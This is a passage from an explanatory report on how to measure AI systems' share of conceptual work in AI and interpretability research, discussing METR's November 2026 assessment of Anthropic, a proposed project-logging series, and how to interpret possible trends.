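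Researchers could turn the design into a series by repeating it each year with new unpublished papers and the same grading form. Kirgis and colleagues already plan more runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. To measure ideas, they could add separate grades for the agents' hypotheses and handling of evidence. Otherwise, a better overall score might mean only that the agents had learned to write more clearly and use a larger dataset.

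### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The newest outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR also concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

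These two conclusions are compatible because development can get faster without AI having the most important ideas. But "on its own" refers to autonomy, so it doesn't rule out that AI systems propose important ideas.

METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish defends the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable for model training but weaker for many interpretability projects, whose methods and results the researchers intend to publish anyway. A series of measurements for this field could therefore probably be more open.

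### What a first interpretability series would need

None of the published figures measures interpretability separately, and it is unclear whether any group tracks it over time. The index and OpenAI's measurements cover research and development as a whole, while the *ZGCM-1* ratings concern only the building of one model. An overall figure could easily hide a different pattern in interpretability, where finding the question and the right concept is a large part of the work.

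The most urgent requirement is a baseline, because researchers can't later recover conversations that nobody recorded this year. A first series could begin with about 20 groups from universities, companies and independent organisations, each logging every project it starts. A coordinating team would choose five projects per group at random. If a rater needs four hours to code a project, coding all 100 twice would take 800 hours. That is feasible for a small team, although 100 projects would give only a rough estimate of the AI share of conceptual work.

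Some groups won't want outsiders to read their logs. Each group could use a language model to classify its logs internally and release only the codes and a small random sample of full records. Anthropic has done a privacy-preserving study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, so analysis on this scale is possible. Human raters would still need to check the sample, and the classifier should stay the same from year to year.

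AI contributions also need more cautious statistics than human ones. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that agents' research is likely to be more correlated than people's because agents share weights, data and training processes. If 20 groups use the same model and it suggests much the same concept to all of them, the series would record 20 AI-originated concepts instead of one. The team should therefore report the number of distinct concepts and which models they came from.

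### Which readings would matter

Bowkis and colleagues describe two stages of automated alignment research that can help interpret a trend in the AI share of conceptual work. In the early stage, people set the targets and directions, and agents do fairly open-ended work within them. In the later stage, agents generate new research paradigms and metrics. Weak-to-strong generalisation is their example of a paradigm, and their example of a metric is performance gap recovered, which people supplied to Anthropic's automated researchers. An equivalent in interpretability would be a new unit of analysis, as features were after single neurons, or a new test of whether an explanation is good.

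The table shows how to read some possible changes. Each assumes that the change is larger than the sampling and rating errors.

| Change in the series | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| AI's share of code and experiments rises, but nothing else does | Agents are carrying out more of people's research |
| AI's share of hypotheses rises, but not of questions, concepts or metrics | Agents are supplying ideas within frameworks that people chose |
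| People intervene less often, and AI's share of concepts is flat | Agents are more autonomous, but people still supply the concepts |
| AI's share of concepts rises, but most have close predecessors | Agents are reintroducing known ideas |
| AI's share of concepts and metrics rises, and independent groups come to depend on them about as often as on human ones | Automation has reached conceptual work |

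The AI share can also rise because people contribute less. If AI systems originated 2 of 40 new concepts one year and 2 of 10 the next, their share would rise from 5% to 20% even though they contributed the same number. The series should always include the raw counts, because a fall in the number of new concepts may be a problem whatever the AI share.

Agents may also begin to do more conceptual work through small decisions that nobody notices. A hundred such decisions could shape what counts as a feature without anyone stating a new concept. To look for this, raters could examine a few projects in full detail each year and ask whether changing any of the agent's routine choices would have changed the main conclusion.
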